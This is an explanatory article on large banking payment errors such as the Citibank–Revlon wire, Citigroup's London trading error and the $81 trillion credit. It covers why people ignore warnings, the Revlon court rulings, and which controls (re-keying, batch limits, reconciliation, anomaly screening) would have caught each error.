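The pop-up combined hard blocks, which cancelled the order concerned and could not be overridden, with soft blocks, which the trader could override. Of the 711 messages, 65 were hard blocks, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader could scroll through the rest of the list 18 lines at a time. At two seconds a line, reading the whole list would have taken about 24 minutes.

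The pop-up offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The second worked whether or not the trader had scrolled down, and the trader clicked it without reading the whole list.

Most of the messages were about individual stocks. The PRA found that the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount, because the software had no price to calculate one from. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the system's term for the total value).

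The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window then showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

This case suggests that a clear statement of the effect helps people find an error only if they read it. The last window gave the correct total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader accepted it. The regulators did not explain why. Someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings may well treat the next window as a formality.

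Other automatic controls stopped most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trader noticed the problem about 11 minutes after the warnings, on a different screen that showed the desk's overall position. The position should have been about $1.1 billion in one direction but was $800 million in the other, and growing. The trader had missed a far larger number in the final window, but went to the second screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded a trade correctly. The trader probably noticed the error there because they had a definite figure in mind and a reason to compare it with the screen.

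Citigroup had some notice that traders dismissed these warnings too easily. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that pointed to a real problem with an order, and explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The PRA noted that earlier that year the bank's internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether overrides in this system and another were appropriate.

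The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed" and criticised Citigroup for not having considered changing it. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million for this and wider failures in its trading controls. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA findings.

Both regulators acknowledged the trader's mistake, but they expected the firm to have controls that would stop it. That expectation is sensible whether the operator or the interface is to blame, since a bank knows that somebody will eventually type a number in the wrong field. The regulators gave most weight to the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London added one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the error.

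### Why people stop reading warnings

People sometimes ignore a warning because it contains no useful information. Suppose, as before, that one payment in 10,000 is wrong. If a warning appears on every wrong payment and on 1% of the correct ones, about one warning in 100 will point to a real error, and checkers have good reason to stop and look. If it appears on every payment, only one warning in 10,000 will point to a real error, and checkers learn nothing from it. The Flexcube warning was probably like this for anyone who sent wires all day, and clicking "YES" was almost always correct.

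People also stop noticing useful warnings. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something a person encounters repeatedly, happens largely without the person's awareness. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning, and kept falling after that. The drop may only mean that a familiar picture takes less effort to recognise, so it doesn't prove that people will disobey the warning.

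In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. Tiredness did not explain the result. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notification.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) reported three more experiments, two of them in the field, in an article also called *The Fog of Warnings*. They found less of this carry-over when a warning looked different from everyday notifications or required a different kind of response. They also argue that the carry-over can affect people who can tell the two kinds of message apart. If so, telling bank staff to take warnings seriously may not achieve much.

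The finding suggests that if a bank's software asks "Do you want to continue?" in the same grey box 50 times a day, staff will probably dismiss a rare and important message in that box, even the first time it appears. None of these experiments tested payment staff, who have more to lose from a careless click than most computer users, so the size of the effect in a bank is unknown.

Anderson and colleagues also tested a warning that changed its appearance each time. It held people's attention considerably better than an ordinary one, both in brain scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. Varying a warning's appearance could reduce habituation, but it wouldn't help if the warning contained nothing useful. If Citibank had changed the colour of its stop sign every day, the checker might have read it more carefully on August 11, but would still have learned only that funds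 would leave the bank.

Flexcube could have given a better warning by requiring the checker to type the total that should leave the bank, and then displaying the total it was about to send. The Revlon checker would have typed $7.8 million and seen $901.7 million. The London trader's experience suggests that people notice a wrong figure more readily when they have a specific one in mind, although a single case can't establish that.

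### When the screen is false

All of these improvements depend on the software displaying the payment accurately. On February 21, 2025, several people at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved a transfer that their screens showed incorrectly, and thieves took about $1.5 billion. North Korea was responsible, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several authorised people had signed, which serves much the same purpose as maker-checker. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer. Their screen showed what looked like a legitimate transaction to the intended destination, according to *The Bybit Heist* from the Wilson Center, a US policy institute. The attackers had tampered with the software behind that screen, and the funds went to them.

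Early accounts differed on where the tampering took place. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security company Trail of Bits published on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' own devices. The Wilson Center instead traced the false display to the wallet software supplier's system. In both accounts, the signers saw one transfer and approved another.

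More signers would not have helped if they had relied on the same display. Even if each had separately compared the screen with the original instruction, they would all have found a match. The false display was a common cause, like the technician's badly adjusted test equipment.

The theft is an extreme case because the attackers wanted the false description to be convincing. But an ordinary software fault can produce a convincing figure by accident, as it did when the London trader's screen showed −58,000,000.

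After the Bybit theft, people again argued over whether the operator or the interface was at fault. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reported the view that the signers had approved the transfer "blindly", without verifying its full details on a separate hardware device. If that device showed the true destination in a form they could read, they had a second description of the transfer and neglected to use it. If it showed only technical data that few people could interpret, they were in much the same position as the Citibank checker looking at FRONT and FUND. A second display protects the approver only if it is independent of the first and shows the recipient and the amount plainly enough to compare with the instruction.

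## Finding the error afterwards and recovering the money

Once a wrong payment has passed every approval, its cost depends mainly on whether the bank can reverse it. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit was about 90,000 times as large as the Revlon payment, but the bank corrected it within hours by changing its own ledger. Citibank spent more than two years in litigation over the money it had sent to Revlon's lenders.

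| Error | Time to discovery | How the bank found it | Where the money went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank for Revlon, 2020 | About 15 hours | The checker reviewed the cash breaks | 315 lenders | Some lenders returned it, others went to court |
| Deutsche Bank, 2015 | By the next day | Not published | A US hedge fund | Returned the next day |
| Deutsche Bank, 2018 | Minutes | Not published | The bank's own account at a clearing house | Cancelled |
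| Citigroup, $81 trillion, 2024 | 90 minutes after posting | A third employee noticed a problem with account balances | It stayed inside the bank | Reversed several hours later |
| Citigroup wealth unit, $6 billion, 2024 | The next business day | Not published | It stayed inside the bank | Reversed |

In the two cases where the method is known, an employee found the error by looking at balances or movements of money, not by rereading the entry. The Revlon checker had already read the entry and thought it was correct.

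Deutsche Bank recovered its $6 billion much more easily than Citibank recovered its $894 million, probably mainly because of who received the money. The hedge fund that Deutsche Bank paid had no claim to the gross figure and presumably wanted to keep trading with the bank, whereas Revlon owed its lenders every dollar Citibank sent them, though not for another three years. Fast discovery helps, but it doesn't explain the difference, because Citibank began asking for its money back about 20 hours after sending it and Deutsche Bank may not have been much quicker.

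### The lenders who refused

Managers acting for about 200 of Revlon's lenders returned about $385 million when Citibank asked. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

The lenders that refused to return the money had a strong financial reason. Revlon seemed likely to default, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender that returned $10 million would have held a loan worth $2 million to $3 million. At those prices, keeping the $500 million was worth roughly $350 million to $400 million to them.

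The managers were also on bad terms with Revlon and Citibank. Nine of the ten had authorised a lawsuit accusing both of improperly moving the loan's collateral to newer loans. The complaint, which described Revlon as insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion, reached the court at 2:06 p.m. on August 12, about 20 minutes before Citibank began asking for its money back.

Six of the ten learned about the principal only from Citibank's notices, while the other four had heard about it earlier that day. An Allstate employee asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?", but later testified to having meant that the report of the money might be wrong. An administrator working with another manager, HPS, was surprised because Citibank's statement had mentioned only interest. None of the ten called Citibank or Revlon to ask. After the notices arrived, an employee of one manager suggested that they could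 "take the money and run", according to Judge Michael Park's separate opinion in the appeal, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022).

Citibank filed its first suit on August 17. Judge Furman barred the managers from spending or moving the money, and it stayed frozen throughout the appeal.

### When a creditor may keep a mistaken payment

The judgment in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* describes the dispute as "a clash between two basic intuitive principles". People should generally return money they receive by mistake, but a creditor who gets back exactly what it lent should generally be able to keep it.

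Under New York law, someone who pays money by mistake can normally recover it, however careless they were, unless the recipient has relied on the payment in a way that would make returning it unjust. If a bank sends a supplier $20 million instead of $2 million, the supplier can't keep the extra $18 million just because the bank should have checked.

The managers relied on the discharge-for-value rule, an exception that lets a creditor keep a third party's mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor misled no one and had no notice of the mistake. "Discharge" means that the payment cancels the debt, and "value" is the claim on the borrower that the creditor gives up.

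The leading case is *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica Intern* (1991), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. In April 1989 Spedley Securities, an Australian company, told its bank, Security Pacific, to wire about $1.97 million to Banque Worms, a French bank to which it owed money. A few hours later Spedley cancelled the order and told Security Pacific to pay a different bank. Security Pacific overlooked the cancellation and paid both. Spedley then went into liquidation, so either Security Pacific or Banque Worms had to bear the loss.

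The court let Banque Worms keep the money without requiring it to show that it had relied on the payment. It wrote that a creditor that receives money "to which it is entitled" and doesn't know of any mistake "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds". The court wanted wires to be final. If a sender could undo a wire whenever it discovered a mistake, a careful recipient would have to wait before using the money.

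### Why the lenders won in February 2021

Furman found that the managers met every condition of the rule. Revlon owed the lenders the money, they had not misled anyone, and they had no notice of the mistake when the money arrived. He was most impressed that each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, to the penny. An executive at one of the managers testified to never having seen such a transfer made by accident in almost 20 years. Furman thought it reasonable to assume that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had meant to send nearly $1 billion.

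The exact match was weaker evidence than it looked. The lenders had no way of knowing that Citibank's staff had entered the exchange as a full repayment, which made the software calculate each lender's principal exactly. A match to the penny makes a typing mistake very unlikely, but this workaround would produce the same match whenever the override failed.

The workaround also made the payment look genuine because Citibank's statement described the interest as "due" on August 11, which would have been true only if Revlon were repaying principal. The lenders didn't know that Citibank was paying everyone interest early for administrative convenience.

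Finding the error a few hours sooner would probably not have helped Citibank under Furman's reading of the law, which depended on what the lenders knew when the money arrived. Citibank argued that, to keep the money, a lender must also have recorded Revlon's debt as paid before learning of the mistake, and that none had. If that were the law, any delay in sending the recall notice could matter. Furman rejected the argument, and the appeal judges decided the case on other grounds.

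### Why the appeals court reversed the ruling

In September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned Furman's judgment for two separate reasons: the managers should have asked about the payment, and Revlon's debt was not yet due.

On the first point, the court applied a test called inquiry notice. Someone who knows enough to make a prudent person ask a question is treated as knowing the answer. The court identified four warning signs:

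- Revlon had to give Citibank three business days' notice before repaying early, and Citibank had to pass this on "promptly", but the lenders had heard nothing.
- Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, so it was hard to see where it could have found nearly $1 billion.
- The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and Revlon could have bought much of it back more cheaply than by repaying it in full.
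- Four days earlier, Revlon had offered to exchange some other notes, in order to prevent this loan from falling due early. That made little sense if it was about to repay the loan anyway.

Furman had considered some of these and found innocent explanations. The contract did not define "promptly", so Citibank might have been allowed to send notice after the payment. Revlon had raised over $800 million that May despite its troubles, and its billionaire owner, Ronald Perelman, had a reputation for rescuing it. The appeals court replied that notice of a repayment would be little use to lenders who already had the money. It added that Revlon had pledged much of its valuable property to borrow in May, which made a second large loan less likely.

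The two courts also disagreed about the test. Furman asked whether the managers reasonably believed that the payment was genuine. The Second Circuit asked whether a prudent investor who could avoid a loss by discovering a mistake would have called to check. A person can reasonably believe that a payment is probably genuine and still have enough doubt to call.

The test had to use a hypothetical prudent investor because the real managers had nothing to gain by calling Citibank. If Citibank confirmed the mistake, they would have to return the money, and if they said nothing, they might keep it. The court therefore gave little weight to the fact that none of the ten managers had been suspicious. This seems right, since they all had the same financial reason not to look closely.

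Four of the managers had at least established that several of their clients had received full repayment. Furman thought this inquiry was sufficient. The Second Circuit disagreed, because this did not explain how an insolvent company had found the money. Like a checker who compares a payment with its instruction, the managers had confirmed that the amount was correct but not that the payment was plausible.

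### Whether the debt had to be due

The court also reasoned that *Banque Worms* protects a creditor that receives money to which it is "entitled", and Revlon did not have to repay this loan until September 2023. In *Banque Worms*, the creditor had demanded repayment of a debt that was already due.

Park agreed with the result but thought this point alone should have decided the case. His argument starts from setoff, a creditor's right to take what it is owed from money it already holds for the debtor. A creditor can normally do this only once the debt is due. Otherwise a bank could empty a customer's account to repay a 30-year mortgage it had granted the week before. Park saw no reason why Revlon's lenders should be able to take Citibank's money in August 2020 when they could not have taken Revlon's own.

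Keele argues in the Arkansas Law Review that courts should reject this "present entitlement" requirement. In Keele's view, the requirement has no historical basis, conflicts with existing cases and could undercut the rule's purpose, and the setoff argument does not justify it.

This criticism has some merit. The rule's standard wording, in a 1937 summary of US law called the First Restatement of Restitution, refers to "a creditor" and does not require the debt to be due. The Second Circuit acknowledged this, but replied that New York's highest court had used the word "entitled" and that none of the New York cases it relied on appeared to involve a debt that was not yet due. But those cases don't settle the matter, because none of those courts had to decide what happens when a payment comes early. The Second Circuit declined to draw any conclusion about notice from *Banque Worms* because notice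 had not been in dispute there, and it could have treated the word "entitled" with the same caution.

The requirement is fair because returning the money left Revlon's lenders with exactly the loan they had agreed to, while keeping it would have given them a repayment no contract promised them. A creditor whose debt is overdue gets no such windfall from a mistaken payment.

Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the main opinion, suggested in an addendum that the rule might not apply to Citibank. Security Pacific had intended to pay Spedley's debt but was wrong about its instructions, whereas Citibank had not intended to pay Revlon's principal and was wrong only about a box on a screen. Park doubted that courts could easily sort mistakes by what the sender had been thinking.

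Leval and a colleague had planned to ask the New York Court of Appeals to decide the question, and Leval had drafted an opinion doing so. They changed their minds mainly because doing so would have taken at least another year. The federal court's view of "entitled" is therefore a prediction about New York law, and the state's highest court could disagree. Citibank would still have won on the warning signs alone. In October 2022, the Second Circuit refused to rehear the case.

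### Contracts that require lenders to return mistakes

After Furman's ruling, banks began adding "Revlon blockers" to loan agreements without waiting for the appeal. These clauses require lenders to return mistaken payments. Park cites law professor Eric Talley's count of 150 to 200 new clauses a month, compared with a single contract that adopted Furman's rule.

The clauses vary, but *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders Does Not...*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, describes their usual contents. A lender gives up any right to rely on discharge for value. It must return a mistaken payment once the administrative agent gives the required notice. The contract may also presume a mistake in certain circumstances. If the lender still refuses to return the money, the agent may be able to deduct the amount from later payments or take over a part of the lender's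 loan equal to that amount.

Many clauses also require lenders to report suspicious payments, such as those that arrive early, come without notice or differ from the announced amount. Such a clause would have required each of Revlon's lenders to tell Citibank about the principal once the lender noticed it. The clause makes the recipient a detective control, with information that the bank's staff may lack.

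The loan market's trade association, LSTA (2022), drafted standard wording for the clauses. After the reversal, it hosted a discussion in which panelists predicted that the clauses would stay. Vinson & Elkins expected the same, because the Second Circuit's decision depends on the facts and on New York law. Without a clause, a lender whose loan was already due and who had no reason to suspect a mistake might still have a good defence against returning the money.

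### Whether easy recovery makes banks careless

If a bank can always get its money back, it has less reason to prevent mistakes. In *Banque Worms* the loss fell on the bank that had made the error, and Revlon's lenders argued that the bank at fault should bear such risks. Furman also thought that banks could and should eliminate the risk, and proposed sending notices with payments.

Park's reply relies on work in law and economics. If a bank discovers its mistake before the recipient has relied on the money, returning it harms nobody, so preventing the mistake is worth only what it would cost to put right. Suppose a bank has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a mistake that would cost it $400 million if the recipients kept the money, but $30 million in legal fees and lost returns if they had to give it back. A control that prevents the mistake costs $200,000 a year. If the recipients can keep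 the money, the bank's expected loss is $400,000 a year and it should buy the control. If they must return it, the expected loss is $30,000 a year and the control is not worth buying. Park would say that the bank is right not to buy it in that case, because the other $370 million would merely move from the bank to the recipients.

This argument is good as long as the bank bears all the costs of its mistake, but Citibank did not in the Revlon case. Revlon needed the consent of most of its 2016 lenders to raise more senior financing, and while the case continued nobody could agree on who those lenders were. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2022 and partly blamed the difficulty of managing its debts out of court. Revlon was in serious trouble before Citibank paid anyone, so the mistake may have made little difference to the outcome. But a clear duty to return the money would have prevented much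 of this harm, because everyone would have known who the lenders were.

Banks still have good reasons to prevent errors even where the law entitles them to recover the money. That right won't help if the recipient has spent the money and gone bankrupt, or is a thief. A bank can also lose returns while its money is frozen. According to Park, Citibank lost tens of millions of dollars this way.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of losing the money made people more careful. After Furman's ruling, many lenders "scrambled to overhaul their processes and procedures", according to Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022). But the firm did not describe the changes or report whether errors became rarer. Citigroup's 23 near misses in 2023 and 2024 all came after the reversal, and without comparable figures for 2021 we can't tell from them whether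 easier recovery made the bank less careful. The rush to adopt return clauses suggests that market participants preferred recovery to deterrence, although lenders gave up little by agreeing, since each had only a remote chance of receiving such a windfall.

The rules also affect how recipients behave. *Receiving Bank Liability for Errors in Wholesale Wire Transfers* argues that US wire transfer law gives receiving banks little incentive to set up error detection, because senders bear the risk of their own mistakes. Furman's rule also gave lenders a reason to keep quiet, because a lender that asked about a payment might lose the money. A duty to return mistaken payments removes that reason, and a reporting clause also makes silence a breach of contract.

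### What the regulators did

Citibank had to explain the payment to its regulators, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called it a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate.

On October 7, 2020, eight weeks after the Revlon payment, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million and ordered it to improve its risk management, data governance and internal controls. The Federal Reserve issued a related order to Citigroup the same day. Neither order mentions the payment. The OCC described the bank's failures as long-standing, and the Federal Reserve said Citigroup had not corrected problems the Fed had already pointed out. The payment may have affected the timing or size of the penalty, but the orders don't show that it did.

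In July 2024 the two regulators fined the group another $136 million, of which $75 million went to the OCC. They said Citigroup had made too little progress on the 2020 orders, especially in improving its data quality. They did not mention the $81 trillion credit of that April. The OCC also required Citibank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the work. It withdrew that requirement in December 2025 but left its 2020 order in force.

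## Controls that test something different

The three people who approved the Revlon payment all relied on the same instruction and the same belief about Flexcube. None of them compared the payment with the $7.8 million that Revlon had sent. A program that made this comparison could have stopped the wires without checking the FRONT and FUND fields.

An additional control helps most when it uses information that the approvers did not use. In the earlier example, where 5% of errors came from a shared belief, two reviewers missed 5.95% of all errors, and a third reduced this only to 5.1%. If the bank instead adds a program that catches half of the errors that reach it, whatever their cause, the share missed falls to about 3%. The third reviewer catches 90% of ordinary slips, compared with the program's 50%, but the program also catches half of the errors caused by the shared belief because its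 result doesn't depend on what the staff believe.

### Entering the payment twice

In blind re-keying, a second person types the amount and the payee from the customer's order without seeing the maker's entry, and a program compares the two versions. If the maker typed $20 million for the manufacturer's $2 million payment, the versions would differ and the program would hold the payment. Because the second person starts with an empty screen, they cannot complete the task by glancing at it and clicking.

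The best evidence for this method comes from research on data entry. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter data once, to enter it and check it by eye, or to enter it twice. Each student worked through 30 data sheets containing six types of data. Those who checked by eye had about 31 times as many errors (2,958% more) as those who entered the data twice, and did not do significantly better than those who entered it once. Two thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability, and some were wrong by more than 0.40.

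In a separate experiment, reported in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011) found that checking by eye left 14 times as many errors in the data as typing the data twice. Reading the data aloud also worked significantly better than checking by eye, which may interest a bank that cannot have every wire typed twice.

Both experiments come from the same laboratory, and students copying data sheets have much less at stake than bank staff. Ratios like these can also be large because the better method leaves hardly any errors, so a bank shouldn't expect a 31-fold improvement. But a checker who compares a finished entry with an order is doing roughly what the least successful checkers in these experiments did. Some hospital laboratories face the same problem with handwritten requests, and CLN, a magazine for laboratory professionals,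 suggests they consider having two separate people enter the data.

Blind re-keying tests whether people copied the order correctly. It would not have helped with the Revlon payment, because a second person who shared the team's belief about the PRINCIPAL field would have made the same entry.

Having two people enter a payment is also weak protection against a false order. If a fraudster writes to the manufacturer's bank with new account details for the supplier, both people will type the fraudster's account number correctly. The bank needs to know whether the name on the new account matches the supplier and whether the supplier asked for the change, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026). The order contains neither answer, but the bank can get the first from the receiving bank and the second from the supplier. Such checks take effort, and 61%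 of the firms in a survey that PYMNTS cites reserve real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments.

### Limits on one payment and on a batch

Software can block any payment above a set amount, but this would have been a poor defence in the Revlon case because Citibank divided the money among 315 lenders. The principal came to $893,944,008.52, an average of about $2.8 million per lender. A limit of $10 million per wire might have stopped a few of the largest payments, but most would have passed, and a bank that sends large wires all day could hardly set its limit much lower.

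A limit on the whole batch would have worked better. If Citibank had capped the total that could leave the bank for one loan in one day at $100 million, the Revlon wires would have been about nine times the cap. The program would have had to count only money leaving the bank, because the correct entry also contained $894 million in principal and a limit on the total amount entered would have stopped it too.

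How well a limit works also depends on what happens once a payment exceeds it. Deutsche Bank built a "bear trap" after its €21 billion error in 2014, but it failed to stop the €28 billion error four years later. The $6 billion payment to the hedge fund also went through in June 2015, perhaps because the bear trap was not yet running or did not cover that desk. Bloomberg reported that after the 2018 error the bank told shareholders it had "significantly improved controls" on large payments, but the public doesn't know what those controls are.

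Limits that staff cannot override worked better than warnings in at least one case. When a Citigroup trader in London entered a $444 billion order, hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of it, while the trader overrode all the soft warnings at once.

A hard limit blocks some correct payments. If Revlon had repaid its loan, Citibank would have needed to send the lenders about $900 million that day. The bank therefore needs someone who can lift the limit, and this person should ask for evidence from outside the team. For a loan repayment, the obvious evidence is that the borrower's money has arrived.

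### Comparing money out with money in

An administrative agent normally passes on what the borrower has paid. Bloomberg's *Citi's $900 Million Loan Error Is Still Perplexing* asked how Citibank's own funds could have gone to the lenders, since the bank was only the agent and Revlon had sent only the interest. It is a good question, because the comparison needs just two numbers:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
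| Received from Revlon | $7.8 million |
| Sent to the lenders | $901.7 million |
| Paid from Citibank's own funds | $893.9 million |

A bank could automate this by keeping a running balance for each loan. Revlon's payment would have raised the balance to $7.8 million, and each wire would have reduced it. The average wire, with interest, was nearly $2.9 million, so the balance would have run out at about the third lender. Checking one wire at a time would have limited the loss to a few million dollars, and adding up the whole batch first would have stopped every wire.

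The comparison works because the record of Revlon's payment comes from an account statement that nobody on the team wrote, so a mistaken belief about the PRINCIPAL field could not have changed it.

Some correct payments would break this rule too. A bank may agree to pay lenders in the morning even though the borrower's money won't arrive until the afternoon. A manager can review each case if this happens once a month, but if it happens 20 times a day, staff will get used to overriding the rule without checking. The comparison also can't detect money sent to the wrong recipient. Sending one lender's $3 million to another, for example, would leave the total unchanged.

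A cheaper alternative is to have the software calculate the total cash that will leave the bank and show it to the approver. Flexcube already had the information to do this, since it warned that funds would leave and its records showed the amounts an hour later. This control doesn't require a link to the account where Revlon's money arrived. But it relies on a person to read the figure and know what to expect, and the London trader clicked "OK" on a correct total of $196 billion. A bank that can compare the two sums automatically should probably do so, and use the displayed total for payments that have no matching receipt.

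### Comparing the wire with the payee's notice

Citibank had a second record of what it intended to pay. At about 5:30 p.m. on August 11, the team sent the lenders notices of the interest they would receive. Judge Furman's ruling gives the figures for one lender, whose notice listed $29,544.59 but whose wire was for $3,411,436.99.

Citibank paid every lender its exact share, so for all 315 lenders the wire was about 115 times the amount in the notice. A program that compared just one lender's notice with its wire would have found the problem, and the notices went out roughly half an hour before the wires.

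The notices were right because the team wrote them to describe the payments it intended to make. If Flexcube had generated them from the maker's entry, they would probably have included the principal as well, and the comparison would not have revealed the error. A bank that automates its notices could easily lose this protection without realizing it.

*What to Take Away From One of the “Biggest Blunders* (Baker and Maimin, 2021) summarises why Furman thought better payment notices were the way to prevent a repeat of the case. Neither Citibank nor the industry had a clear standard form for them. Banks often sent notices late or not at all, and the notices commonly contained mistakes, although several people handled the wires themselves. Furman recommended that banks create a standard notice, alone or through a trade association. A lender that received $3.4 million after a clear notice of $29,544.59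 would then have trouble arguing that it had no sign of a mistake.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit later overturned Furman's judgment, but his proposal doesn't depend on that ruling. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on the recipient to compare the notice with the wire after the money has left the bank. The Revlon lenders had both, but none of the ten managers who kept the money called Citibank to ask about the difference. A clearer form would have done more to strengthen the bank's position in court than to prompt a call.

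The bank can also make this comparison before release, when it has strong reason to act on a mismatch. Furman's complaint about the quality of notices matters even more at that stage. If 5% of notices contained mistakes, a correct payment to 315 lenders would produce about 16 mismatches, and staff would soon learn to expect them. Late notices would delay the wires. A bank would therefore have to improve its notices as Furman suggested before it could rely on them to stop a payment.

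### Screening for unusual payments

Anomaly screening compares each payment with what is normal for the customer, the account or the type of transaction. A program might hold a $20 million payment from the manufacturer to a supplier because the manufacturer has never paid that supplier more than $3 million. Unlike a fixed limit, anomaly screening can flag a small payment if it is unusual for the customer and allow a large one if it is normal.

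After its two errors of April 2024, Citigroup set up a control of this kind, a companywide tool to help vet large, anomalous payments and transfers, according to people cited in *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025). The bank referred only to "enhanced preventative measures". Nobody has published how the tool identifies anomalous payments, how many it stops or how many of those turn out to be errors.

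A tool like this ought to catch $81 trillion, or $6 billion in a transfer that should have been under $6 million. These are the easiest errors to catch, though, and how much else it finds depends on its settings. Anna Kooi, who advises banks at the accounting firm Wipfli, told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that two employees' failure to notice the $81 trillion could indicate gaps in "alert thresholds", among other things.

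The Revlon payment would have been harder for a tool to catch. Each lender received a sum that matched its share of the loan, and most loans are fully repaid only once, so there is no history to compare the payment with. A tool might have flagged the batch as unusually large, but the team would then have had to explain the size, and it thought it knew the reason.

Every false alarm takes up someone's time. If a bank sends 5,000 wires a day and the program flags 1% of them, staff will have 50 alerts to review. At ten minutes each, this takes more than eight hours. Halving the threshold to catch smaller errors could multiply the alerts several times. People also become careless at this kind of work, since nearly every alert will concern a correct payment.

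Sanctions screening shows the risk of generating more alerts than staff can handle. Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million in August 2026, mostly for breaches between February and November 2022. Britain had added many Russian names to its sanctions lists after the invasion of Ukraine, which put "significant strain" on the bank's handling of alerts, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). Delays in reviewing and escalating alerts, and some human error, appear to have contributed to the breaches. Sanctions screening looks for forbidden names, but a backlog of alerts would also be a problem for a control that looks for odd amounts.

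### Holding a payment before release

A bank can also hold large wires overnight, which gives staff more time to notice a mistake while they can still cancel the payment.

Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit waited overnight for processing after it was approved, according to The Irish Times. The delay was not intended as a control, and nobody caught the mistake that night. A third employee noticed the error only after posting, when the changed account balances provided new information.

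A delay alone would probably not have stopped the Revlon payment. The checker found the error from cash breaks that existed only because the money had moved. If the wires had still been waiting the next morning, they would have caused no breaks, and the team would have had the same screenshots that the maker misread the evening before. A delay therefore helps little unless the bank uses the time to make another comparison, for example by forecasting the next day's cash movements and checking why $894 million is due to leave.

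Delaying every payment would be expensive. At an interest rate of 5%, one day's interest on the estimated $5.4 trillion that banks wire daily is about $740 million. Most of this would pass from recipients to senders, but missed deadlines are a real loss. Revlon's letter specified August 11 for the exchange, and its interest money arrived shortly before 5:00 p.m., so an overnight hold would have missed that date. A bank could reasonably hold only payments that are very large, go to a new payee or have failed another check.

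### Removing the manual step

The most thorough remedy is to remove the manual step where the error occurred. If software could pay interest to selected lenders, nobody would need to enter a false repayment of principal. If it calculated the net amount owed to a hedge fund, a junior employee could not choose the gross amount instead.

Citigroup has favoured this remedy. After the Revlon error, its finance chief, Mark Mason, blamed "manual steps" in the loan system, according to American Banker's *Citi using Revlon snafu to fix risk management*. The bank had already decided to move its syndicated loans to another program, Loan IQ, after a review that began in 2019, The National reported. One of Gillespie's sources said the bank has also fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion credit.

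Automation suits a task that is the same every time. It is harder to justify for an exchange of loans with unusual terms, because a programmer can misunderstand the terms as easily as a maker can, and a wrong rule then affects every payment that uses it. Modernising systems doesn't necessarily make a particular error impossible either. Deutsche Bank cut its operating systems from 45 to 32 under the chief executive who left soon after the €28 billion transfer, according to Fortune's *Deutsche Bank Accidentally Transferred $35 Billion It Didn’t Owe* (2018), and it was still possible to enter euros for yen.

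Outsiders cannot yet judge how well Citigroup's changes have worked. The group was still under its regulators' orders in October 2026 and hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 to persuade them to lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

### Nine controls and four errors

The table applies each control to four of the errors, assuming that the control covers the transaction, even if it is a transfer inside the bank, and that staff act on what the control finds.

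| Control | Citibank for Revlon, 2020 | Deutsche Bank, $6 billion, 2015 | Citigroup, $81 trillion, 2024 | Citigroup wealth unit, $6 billion, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-keying | Would miss | Unknown | Would catch | Would catch |
| Limit per payment | Unknown | Unknown | Would catch | Would catch |
| Limit per batch | Would catch | Unknown | Would catch | Would catch |
| Money out against money received | Would catch | Unknown | Would catch | Unknown |
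| Total cash leaving the bank | Would catch | Unknown | Would miss | Would miss |
| Wire against payee's notice | Would catch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anomaly screening | Unknown | Would catch | Would catch | Would catch |
| Delay alone | Would miss | Unknown | Would miss | Unknown |
| Removing the manual step | Would catch | Would catch | Would catch | Would catch |

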